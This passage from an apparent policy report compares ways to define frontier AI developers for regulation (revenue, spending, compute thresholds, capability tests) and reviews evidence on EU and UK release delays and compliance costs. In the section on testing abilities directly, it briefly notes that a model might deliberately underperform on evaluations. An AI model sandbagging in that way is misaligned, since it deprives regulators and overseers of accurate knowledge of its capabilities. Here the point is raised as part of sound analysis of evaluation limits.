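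Revenue is much easier to establish, but the right threshold is not obvious. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low one would still catch start-ups, and they criticise a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. They are more favourable to a Texas proposal of $100 billion, but in 2025 that would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, which would defeat the purpose of a frontier law.

### Where revenue misleads

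Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can afford when investors pay its costs instead of customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a laboratory like this trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the states would put it in the lower tier, although it could easily pay for an audit. The FRONTIER Act's second tier depends partly on AI spending, but it would also exclude such a laboratory until its revenue passed $50 million over three years.

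Counting affiliates' revenue fixes the opposite problem, where a laboratory looks small because its parent company makes the sales. Google DeepMind cannot avoid the upper tier by citing only its own revenue, because Alphabet's counts too. But the result can depend on details of ownership. A start-up that takes $5 billion from a large technology company for a minority stake may stay in the lower tier, while one that the same company controls moves to the upper tier immediately.

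SB 53 does not define revenue, so its treatment of non-profits is unclear. American charities normally record donations as revenue, but companies do not record the sale of new shares that way. A non-profit that received $600 million in grants for a training run might therefore count as a large frontier developer, while a start-up that raised the same amount from investors would not. This difference seems unrelated to either danger or the ability to pay.

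Whether a Chinese developer meets the revenue test can depend heavily on businesses unrelated to AI. Alibaba would meet it through online shopping alone. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and has the same controlling owner, so the fund's income should count towards DeepSeek's revenue. Neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer is a listed company that publishes full accounts, so an official in California would have trouble checking the total. This would matter only if DeepSeek had begun a training run above 10^26 operations and did enough business in California for the state's law to apply.

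### Spending, computing capacity and users

Research spending shows how hard a company is trying to build advanced AI, whether or not it sells anything. It also includes work that a count of training compute can leave out. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could escape oversight by excluding discarded branches of a project and repeated computation from the count. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run.

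The period over which spending is counted matters as much as the amount. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, counting affiliates, instead of the earlier $1 billion in one year. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year would meet the 36-month threshold, with $1.2 billion, but not the one-year threshold. The change makes the class considerably larger and would probably bring in a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence.

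Companies would have some room to adjust their reported research spending. Ball's draft counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so a company could exclude a project by describing it as ordinary product development. Accounting rules also treat similar projects differently. A company that rents $1 billion of computing for research records the cost as it uses it, but one that buys $1 billion of chips may spread the cost over five years and record $200 million a year. Private companies do not usually publish these figures. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law to warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, hardly any may comply. A spending test would also wrongly include big spenders with mediocre results and miss a company that cheaply copied a better model.

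Computing capacity, meaning the chips a company owns or rents, indicates what it could train next. Alongside its better-known compute threshold, Biden's 2023 order required reports on any computing cluster for AI training that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, or in a month at the roughly 40% efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. An authority could therefore learn of a developer before the developer had trained anything dangerous.

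A test based on computing capacity is relatively easy to verify, because data centres are large and cloud companies know what they have rented out. But a test that counted only the chips a company owns would include cloud companies that only rent their chips to others, and miss developers that own none. If the law assigned rented chips to the customer, a developer could spread its work over several providers or countries, which would slow training but might keep each cluster below the limit. Much of a successful company's capacity also goes to answering users' questions, so the test would partly measure how much people use its products.

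The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect at once. Ball's draft has a separate threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. If minors might use its products, a company above that threshold would have to publish a document describing how its models should behave. The threshold suits this duty because harm to children depends on how many of them use a product.

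A threshold based on user numbers suits catastrophic risk much less well. The research model that did most of the damage in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had not been released, so it had no customers to count. Developers of open-weight models often cannot know how many people use them. A popular homework app built on another company's model could pass the threshold even if its owner had never trained a model. A company could also manipulate the count by dividing its service into several products or no longer requiring people to log in.

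Of these measures, research spending comes closest to identifying the companies that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan. It would work better replacing revenue in the mixed design than as the only trigger, because the compute test would exclude companies like Apple if they had spent heavily on research without training a frontier model.

### How other laws single out large firms

Legislators have faced the same choice with online platforms and banks. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with harmful content and similar risks on the largest platforms, while its Digital Markets Act restricts "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Britain's equivalent of the Digital Markets Act gives certain firms "strategic market status". Bommasani and colleagues note that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision because their failure could damage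 the whole financial system.

| Law | Main size test | Does passing the test settle the matter? | Can officials include a firm below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year | No, the firm can contest it | Yes, after an investigation |
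| UK strategic market status | Turnover of £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | No, the regulator must also find entrenched market power and strategic significance | No |
| US bank supervision | $250 billion in assets | Yes | Yes, from $100 billion |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to a pure bright-line rule, and disputes about it have often been over how to count users. The online fashion shop Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users, but argued that only about 31 million should count because the rest were not viewing products from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen those products. Amazon argued that online shops did not pose the systemic risks the law targets, and lost two months later. A company above the user threshold cannot leave the class by showing that it is harmless,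 and neither can a frontier developer in California.

Fixed thresholds can also miss a dangerous firm. In 2018, Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter regulation of American banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023, and the government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to guarantee all its deposits. The Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter rules to a bank of that size, but had used it only lightly. A power to regulate firms below the threshold therefore helps only if officials are willing to use it early.

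Firms also adjust their behaviour to how they are measured. Toner and Fist cite people who split large bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. The biggest international banks have similarly shrunk their balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators take the figures that determine their extra capital requirements. The Basel Committee, which designed that test, proposed in 2024 to use averages over the year instead. A spending threshold for AI developers that covers three years is likewise harder to avoid by timing than one that covers a single year.

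Like the EU's AI Act, the Digital Markets Act uses a numerical presumption that a company can try to rebut. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued that its market value was a poor indicator of its power in Europe because most of it came from its business in China. The General Court rejected that argument in July 2024 because the wealth could still support TikTok in Europe. The same reasoning supports counting a parent company's revenue when its laboratory is small.

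Apple and Microsoft persuaded the European Commission in February 2024 that iMessage and Bing should not have gatekeeper duties, although both services passed the numerical test. Two months later the Commission imposed those duties on Apple's iPad operating system, which had not met all of the test's thresholds. The Commission can therefore correct the test's mistakes in both directions, but each case took months to investigate.

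British regulators have to do even more work for each firm. The Competition and Markets Authority investigated Google's search business for nine months before giving it strategic market status in October 2025. At Heim and Koessler's estimated growth rate, the compute used for the largest training runs almost triples in that time. Such a process would be too slow for individual models, but it could work for companies, and a British designation lasts five years. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that companies are a more stable target.

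A designation is more vulnerable to appeal when it doesn't rest on a firm numerical rule. A council of American regulators declared the insurer MetLife systemically important in 2014. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost MetLife, and the company left the class. An AI authority that chose developers case by case would need detailed reasons for each decision and would be arguing with companies that know far more about their models than it does.

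### Evidence that would decide the question

OpenAI and xAI are the only two developers known to be above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's May 2026 list. Both would probably also meet any reasonable test of company size, so they provide little evidence about which trigger is better. The choice will matter more when the two tests select different companies.

The most useful evidence would be a dangerous model from a company below the size threshold. Government testers might find, for example, that a start-up with $40 million in revenue had built a model as helpful to a hacker as the best from OpenAI or Google. If the start-up had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, this would favour a compute threshold over a revenue threshold. If it had used fewer, both thresholds would have missed the model. One such company could be an exception. A size threshold would miss very little if small companies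 stayed years behind, but if several caught up within months, it would identify little more than which companies had built such models first.

Knowing what causes accidents would help to decide what the law should regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan's view would gain support if most serious incidents came from stolen secrets, sabotage by employees or careless management. The 2026 incidents partly support it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to isolate their tests properly. But Anthropic's later simulations suggested that the choice of model mattered too. Neither kind of trigger would cover the outside partner that built Anthropic's test environments, unless that partner also developed frontier models.

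Even good evidence may leave some disagreement, because people differ over which mistakes are worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) distinguishes between burdening a company that poses little risk and failing to examine a dangerous one. It suggests that expert regulators could quickly exempt low-risk companies, which would make it safer to set a low threshold.

Under California's SB 53, smaller frontier developers face no fine if they fail to report an incident. The state will therefore probably hear mostly about accidents at large companies, which could make company size look like a better guide to risk than it is.

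## Does training compute still identify the most dangerous models?

Heim and Koessler defended training compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, not as a measure of danger. The EU's AI Act and the three US state laws all start from training compute, so whether that filter still works matters for all of them.

### What a first filter has to do

Heim and Koessler's case depends on compute correlating with prediction errors, prediction errors with ability, and ability with risk. All three correlations are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

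They therefore conclude that the duties a law triggers at a compute threshold should mostly be light or reversible. Crossing the threshold can justify notification, testing and temporary security measures, and the developer should be able to drop the security measures if the tests find nothing worrying. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

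In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws, which researchers often fit to fewer than 100 models, predict how well a model will guess the next token much more reliably than they predict when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

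Hooker also showed that small models were catching up. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. Training a small model on a huge amount of text can take more compute than training a large one on little.

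Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real problems but paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. Both sides agree that compute should not be the only measure, but they disagree about whether it is still good enough to serve as the first filter. That depends on the kind of mistake it makes. A first filter can tolerate many false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model pays for some tests and the tests reveal the mistake. It can tolerate few omissions, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter leaves out, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

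### More models above a fixed threshold

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many. Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and training length. It then estimated how many other models would pass a given threshold, based on the historical pattern of a few very large models and many smaller ones.

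| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 | Notable models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, released in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and that a single training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The projections count only "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used or otherwise important. They also treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models than the projections suggest.

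Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but the list CSIS cited in May 2026 had only three. Growth may have been slower than expected, but missing disclosures probably explain part of the gap. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25, but it rated only nine of its compute estimates for them as high-precision and called ten others speculative.

When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method does not work for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use when answering. The mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, whereas the list CSIS cited put it above 10^26.

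The growth is easier to see at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one available model officially above it and a few more that were estimated to be. A year later, Epoch AI had counted 33, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the EU threshold.

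Whether a law should still cover an old model above the compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. A law about unprecedented abilities has little reason to cover GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But a law meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should stop covering an old model only when society has become better at defending itself or tests have shown that the model was never dangerous.

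A fixed threshold also excludes fewer companies as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental. They cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $4 million at the end of 2026, which many start-ups could afford.

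### Capable models below the thresholds

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 was an early sign of this in December 2024. Its training compute was about a third of the EU threshold, by the 6 × N × D formula. The table applies the same formula to newer open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, using figures from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and includes Llama 3.1 for comparison.

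| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
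| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |

DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beats OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and falls slightly short of their successors. DeepSeek estimates that the model is three to six months behind the frontier. V4-Flash roughly matches GPT-5.2 on reasoning but does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest tasks for AI agents.

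The formula therefore puts Meta's 2024 model well inside the EU's upper tier. V4-Flash is much better at reasoning but falls well outside the tier because it took only a fifteenth of the compute to train. Hooker expected compute thresholds to miss models like this, and the example is more persuasive than her leaderboard examples because it compares the models' compute directly.

Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, came even closer to the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that when the model was released in July 2026, it ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office tasks.

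K3's total parameter count allows only a rough limit on its training compute. If K3 used 3.2% of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 did, it had about 90 billion active parameters and would have needed roughly 190 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. That is more than five times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3 was therefore probably below the American threshold, at least in pre-training, though it may well have passed the EU's.

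These comparisons are limited because a high score on reasoning or office work does not prove that a model can help somebody build a weapon, and because developers choose which results to publish. But the argument for compute thresholds also depends on treating general ability as a guide to danger, and if that is reasonable for models above the threshold, it is also reasonable for models below it.

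### Computing used to answer questions

Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 with reinforcement learning, which improves ability far more per operation than pre-training does. The EU and California count both kinds of training equally towards a model's total training compute. Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. A small amount of this training made o1 much better at graduate-level science questions and difficult mathematics, while the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

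The computing a finished model uses for its answers doesn't count at all. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, but performs about as well on reasoning tasks when users let it think for longer. This extra thinking is cheap compared with training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, 100,000 tokens of reasoning from V4-Flash take:

2 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 10^5 = 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP

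A million attempts of that length would take an attacker 2.6 × 10^21 operations, about a thousandth of the number used to train the model. What the model can do in practice depends partly on the user's budget, which no regulator can know when the developer reports the model's training compute.

Heim and Koessler considered this problem, citing estimates that improvements after pre-training, including better ways of prompting a model, could help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They doubted that such methods would let a small model overtake one from several generations later, since large models benefit too. V4-Flash fits that view, because it made up only a fourfold difference, and only on some tasks.

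But a gain of 5 to 20 times is about the size of the gap between the EU and American thresholds. Reasoning may leave the ranking of models released at the same time mostly unchanged while greatly increasing what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do. It is therefore a bigger problem for fixed thresholds than for ranking models by compute. Heim and Koessler suggested setting a threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind.

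Caputo (2025) went further in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws based on training compute could fail just as new risks appeared. He cited reports that the largest pre-training runs had disappointed their developers and that companies were running short of text. But pre-training is still growing. V4-Pro used more than twice as many tokens as V3 and about three times the compute.

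Caputo's other argument has held up better. Regulators could rely on compute partly because only a few well-known companies could afford the largest training runs. If more companies can reach the frontier by other methods, watching those few is no longer enough. He thought the EU would have to interpret the phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" very broadly to cover the new sources of ability.

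### What to include in the count

Distillation gives developers another way to stay below a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI through its chips, lists it among the main threats to such thresholds. The size of the threat depends on whether the law counts the teacher model's compute. Several other choices about what to count also change the total.

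DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have passed the EU threshold with another 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of its pre-training compute, and the formula for estimating compute is not accurate enough to settle such a small difference. DeepSeek also did a lot of work after pre-training, when it trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. In Heim and Koessler's examples, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, but in one large case it added 14%.

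| Rule for counting V4-Pro | Estimated total | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training plus 1% for later training | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training plus 14% for later training | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training, counting all 1.6 trillion parameters as active | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes, and above the US threshold |

The last rule, which counts every parameter, overstates the computation because most parameters are idle for any given token. Hooker argued, however, that a mixture-of-experts model's performance depends on all its experts, and that laws should specify which computation they count. A regulator who mistook this for a reason to put every parameter into the formula would get a figure 33 times too high.

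Heim and Koessler thought that the exact method of measuring compute was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error is equivalent to about seven weeks of growth. Their reasoning holds for a company whose next model will be far above the threshold, but not for a developer that trains efficiently and stays close to it, intentionally or not.

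Casper and colleagues wanted to count training compute more strictly than the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with 4 × 10^24 operations each and releases the best one. Counting only the released version gives 4 × 10^24, but counting the whole project gives 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. Casper and colleagues prefer the second total because the discarded versions helped the developer find the best one.

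Casper and colleagues would exempt compute used only to make a model safer, such as by training it to refuse criminal requests, so that no developer has a reason to skip this work. Since companies might describe ordinary improvements as safety work, they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Developers would also have to count any resource of their own that they had released in, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource.

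Large amounts of synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can take more compute to generate than to train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes pre-training with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^24 operations to generate them all. Training the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on the same tokens once would take only 1.4 × 10^24.

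The K2-Horizon team also published its training data. Other developers can now use that data for free, and under Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources, they would not have to count the compute used to produce it. As more good data and models become free, even an accurate count of a developer's own compute will leave out more of what made its model capable.

### Which mistakes are growing

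At the American threshold of 10^26, there is more evidence that missed models are increasing than that false alarms are. The few models known to exceed it are recent ones from leading companies. Meanwhile, DeepSeek has come within months of the frontier with about a tenth of that compute, and Kimi K3 probably came closer still without reaching the threshold in pre-training. If Epoch AI's projections are right, false alarms will become common at 10^26 later in the decade.

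The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a growing number of ageing models, such as GPT-4, and increasingly misses efficient ones, such as V4-Flash. The Commission can correct both kinds of mistake case by case, but the American states cannot extend their rules to a model below their threshold, even though that threshold is higher and misses more models.

Both critics and supporters of compute thresholds have questioned their use for specialised models. Hooker found that one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological data. It did so sixfold, without seeming clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, were unsure that they made sense in biology, where data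 quality matters more and models need about a hundredth of the compute.

Compute may still show where a new danger will appear first. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that is still true, tests on the largest models should reveal a new ability before cheaper models have it. By DeepSeek's own estimate, the warning would come three to six months ahead. Officials could use that time to prepare, but a compute threshold would still place no duties on the developer of the cheaper model.

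### Testing abilities directly

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Officials worried about biological weapons, for example, can ask experts to test how much a model would help someone make one. Hooker wanted governments to name the risks that concerned them and choose tests for those risks.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons why tests of a model's abilities cannot replace training compute as the first filter. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them, and the model might deliberately underperform. Forecasts of abilities are also unreliable, so a developer would not know before training whether it needed stronger security.

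Transformer adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of harmless models, and that the cost would fall hardest on start-ups. This is a good argument against fully testing every model, but a regulator could still use a cheaper screen. Developers already publish general test scores to attract users, and the regulator could use those scores to decide which models below the compute threshold to examine more closely. Some developers might then publish fewer scores or deliberately lower them.

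### Moving the threshold with the technology

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because dangerous abilities then need less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies can then build models that cross it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this conflict and add that better defences, or evidence that models are safer than people feared, would also support a higher threshold. A formula based only on compute cannot account for these factors.

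A relative threshold would move automatically with the largest training run. Heim and Koessler mention the option of setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would be within that range, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have captured a cumulative total of 235 by then. The relative threshold would keep the regulator's work manageable and remove most ageing models from the class.

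A relative threshold would also leave out more of the efficient models. With Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, nearly five times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. A bigger run by xAI would raise the threshold further without making any other company's model safer. Developers would also have to know how much compute their largest competitor had used, which is often secret. A relative threshold makes sense for a law that covers only unprecedented models, but is a poor choice for one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger.

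Hooker's version would depend less on compute. She proposed ranking models each year on an index of several measures, including tests for specific risks, and examining the top 5 to 10%. The EU uses a similar relative threshold for the risk of poverty, which it defines as an income below 60% of the median. With a relative threshold, regulators would always have real models to examine and could build up expertise.

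But a percentage fixes the share of models the regulator examines, regardless of how many are dangerous. If 20 of 100 models were dangerous, examining the top 10% would miss at least half of them, and if none were dangerous, ten models would still have to undergo the examination. The result would also depend on which models the regulator included in the ranking. Adding 100 weak models would double the number it had to examine.

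"Effective compute" would adjust the count for better algorithms. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matched one trained with 10^26 operations using older methods, the new model's effective compute would be 10^26. It is hard to choose what counts as a match. Prediction error is easy to compare but is a poor guide to danger, while practical tests have the same problems as other ways of measuring abilities. An outside regulator would also need to know a lot about the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler recommended the measure for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation.

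### Counting the whole project, and combining measures

Total development compute would include experiments, failed versions and the training of teacher models, so a threshold based on it would be harder to avoid than one based on the final run. If compute follows the same pattern as Appenzeller and Perault's estimate for cost, up to 90% of it is used before the final run, and the total could be ten times the final run's compute. Legislators who adopted this measure without raising the threshold would greatly enlarge the class of frontier developers.

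Shared research is also hard to assign to a particular model. Epoch AI has compared total research computing with final training runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, by matching each company's reported spending with the models it released about three months later. Assuming a different delay could change the result. The more shared work a law counts, the more it measures the company instead of the model, and the closer it comes to the research-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

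Casper and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the duties. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by switching between human-written training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided its duties by keeping either figure low. Even a rule triggered by either threshold would probably miss a model developed with little compute and little money.

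To catch those models, a law also needs a test of ability. Transformer suggests covering models that exceed a compute or cost threshold and any others with similar abilities, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", because a developer with a small training budget might not know that the law applied until it had trained its model.

Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by making the duties begin at different times. A developer planning a very large run would have to notify the regulator and secure its model in advance, as under the EU's rules. A developer below the compute threshold would have no duties during training, but would have to do full safety tests before release if its model's general scores were close to those of the leading models. This would probably have covered V4-Pro, and perhaps V4-Flash, without requiring every start-up to test for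 biological weapons. It would not cover accidents during training or internal testing, such as OpenAI's in July 2026, if the model was below the threshold.

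## Do the extra duties delay models or burden small firms?

Opponents of frontier laws predict that developers will hold new models back from places that regulate them, and that compliance will most burden the companies with the least money. The evidence includes a large study of delayed releases and a few cost estimates, but almost none of it comes from a time when anyone was enforcing a frontier law.

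### What 375 releases show

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The four companies released 11% of the models later in the EU than in the United States, or never released them there. In Britain the figure was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

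Those percentages come to roughly 41 models in the EU and 26 in Britain, so the 68 cases in the dataset seem to count a model twice if a company held it back from both markets. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. By that count, regulation was the main reason for holding a model back in about 7% of the 750 possible cases (375 models in two markets).

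The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text models. Meta, for instance, kept an image-processing Llama model out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, and Space War reports that the dispute was about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

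### What the study cannot show

It is hard to tell from public sources why a company delayed a product. A company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator, and one that is negotiating with a regulator may prefer to say nothing. Commentators also attribute delays loosely. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) attributed Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR, although the AI Act's duties for model providers were still nine months away.

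The headline percentages give equal weight to minor variants and flagship models, and to short and permanent delays. Access to the best models has been better than these percentages suggest. Britain never had to wait for a model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model through its API from the start.

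Because the United States is the baseline, the method would also miss a delay that affected every country. If a developer postponed a worldwide launch by a month to finish a risk assessment for the European Commission, the study would record no delay. For the same reason, it can't show whether California's SB 53 delayed any launches.

Timing is the biggest limitation. The dataset covers 96 months, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, after the data ends. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

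Companies could also avoid delay during that first year by releasing a model without meeting the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that providers could put off their summaries of training data, or publish very little, without penalty. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many had done so. A summary takes much less work than a systemic-risk assessment, so the absence of delays is weak evidence that the heavier duties are easy to meet.

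GovAI found that delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. The researchers suggest this is because the companies had built up their compliance departments and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

### The British government's fear of losing access

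The study partly supports Jonathan Reynolds's argument that Britain might lose access to foreign models if it made testing compulsory, since companies evidently hold models back from Britain for legal reasons. But Britain had these delays without any frontier law. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain the month after its launch elsewhere, and the AI Act cannot explain the delay in Britain.

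The EU had a higher rate of delays than Britain, even though Britain kept broadly the same data protection law. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied. If that is right, a British frontier law would be more likely to cause delays if it left developers unsure whether it covered them. The Commons business committee's proposal would leave them unsure unless Parliament added a definition.

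*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, is more precise than Reynolds about the risk, arguing that companies may leave the British market if it imposes requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends following the Seoul commitments and the EU's rules for the most powerful models. On this reasoning, Britain could copy California's incident reporting with little risk of companies leaving, but would run a greater risk if it required a test that no other government did.

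The European Commission's new powers let it evaluate models before release, according to Stan, so compulsory testing may soon have a precedent. Reynolds's argument will look much weaker if the leading companies keep launching in the EU on the same day as in the United States. But if they start to leave the EU out, Britain would have good reason to worry, because its market is smaller.

Some recent losses of access were unrelated to European law. OpenAI and Anthropic limited certain models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and its restricted version of Mythos. GovAI's researchers think American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation. That obstacle would remain even if British ministers declined to legislate.

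### Estimates of what compliance costs

People arguing about the AI Act often cite estimates that compliance can make up 17% of the cost of an AI system and can cost as much as €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites both. These figures concern AI systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, not the training of frontier models. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Commission's own impact assessment, from the same year, does not cover such rules either.

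*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models. It priced a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation. It assumed each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. Its figures add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, €980,000 at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26.

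That is 1.34%, 0.42% and 0.07% of the investment in the model. The percentages are low partly because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips outright, which makes the investment very large. It also assumed that they already had teams to test their models, which OpenAI has but a start-up may not. The estimate leaves out the cost of protecting parameters from theft, which could be considerable. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and used the results to argue for them.

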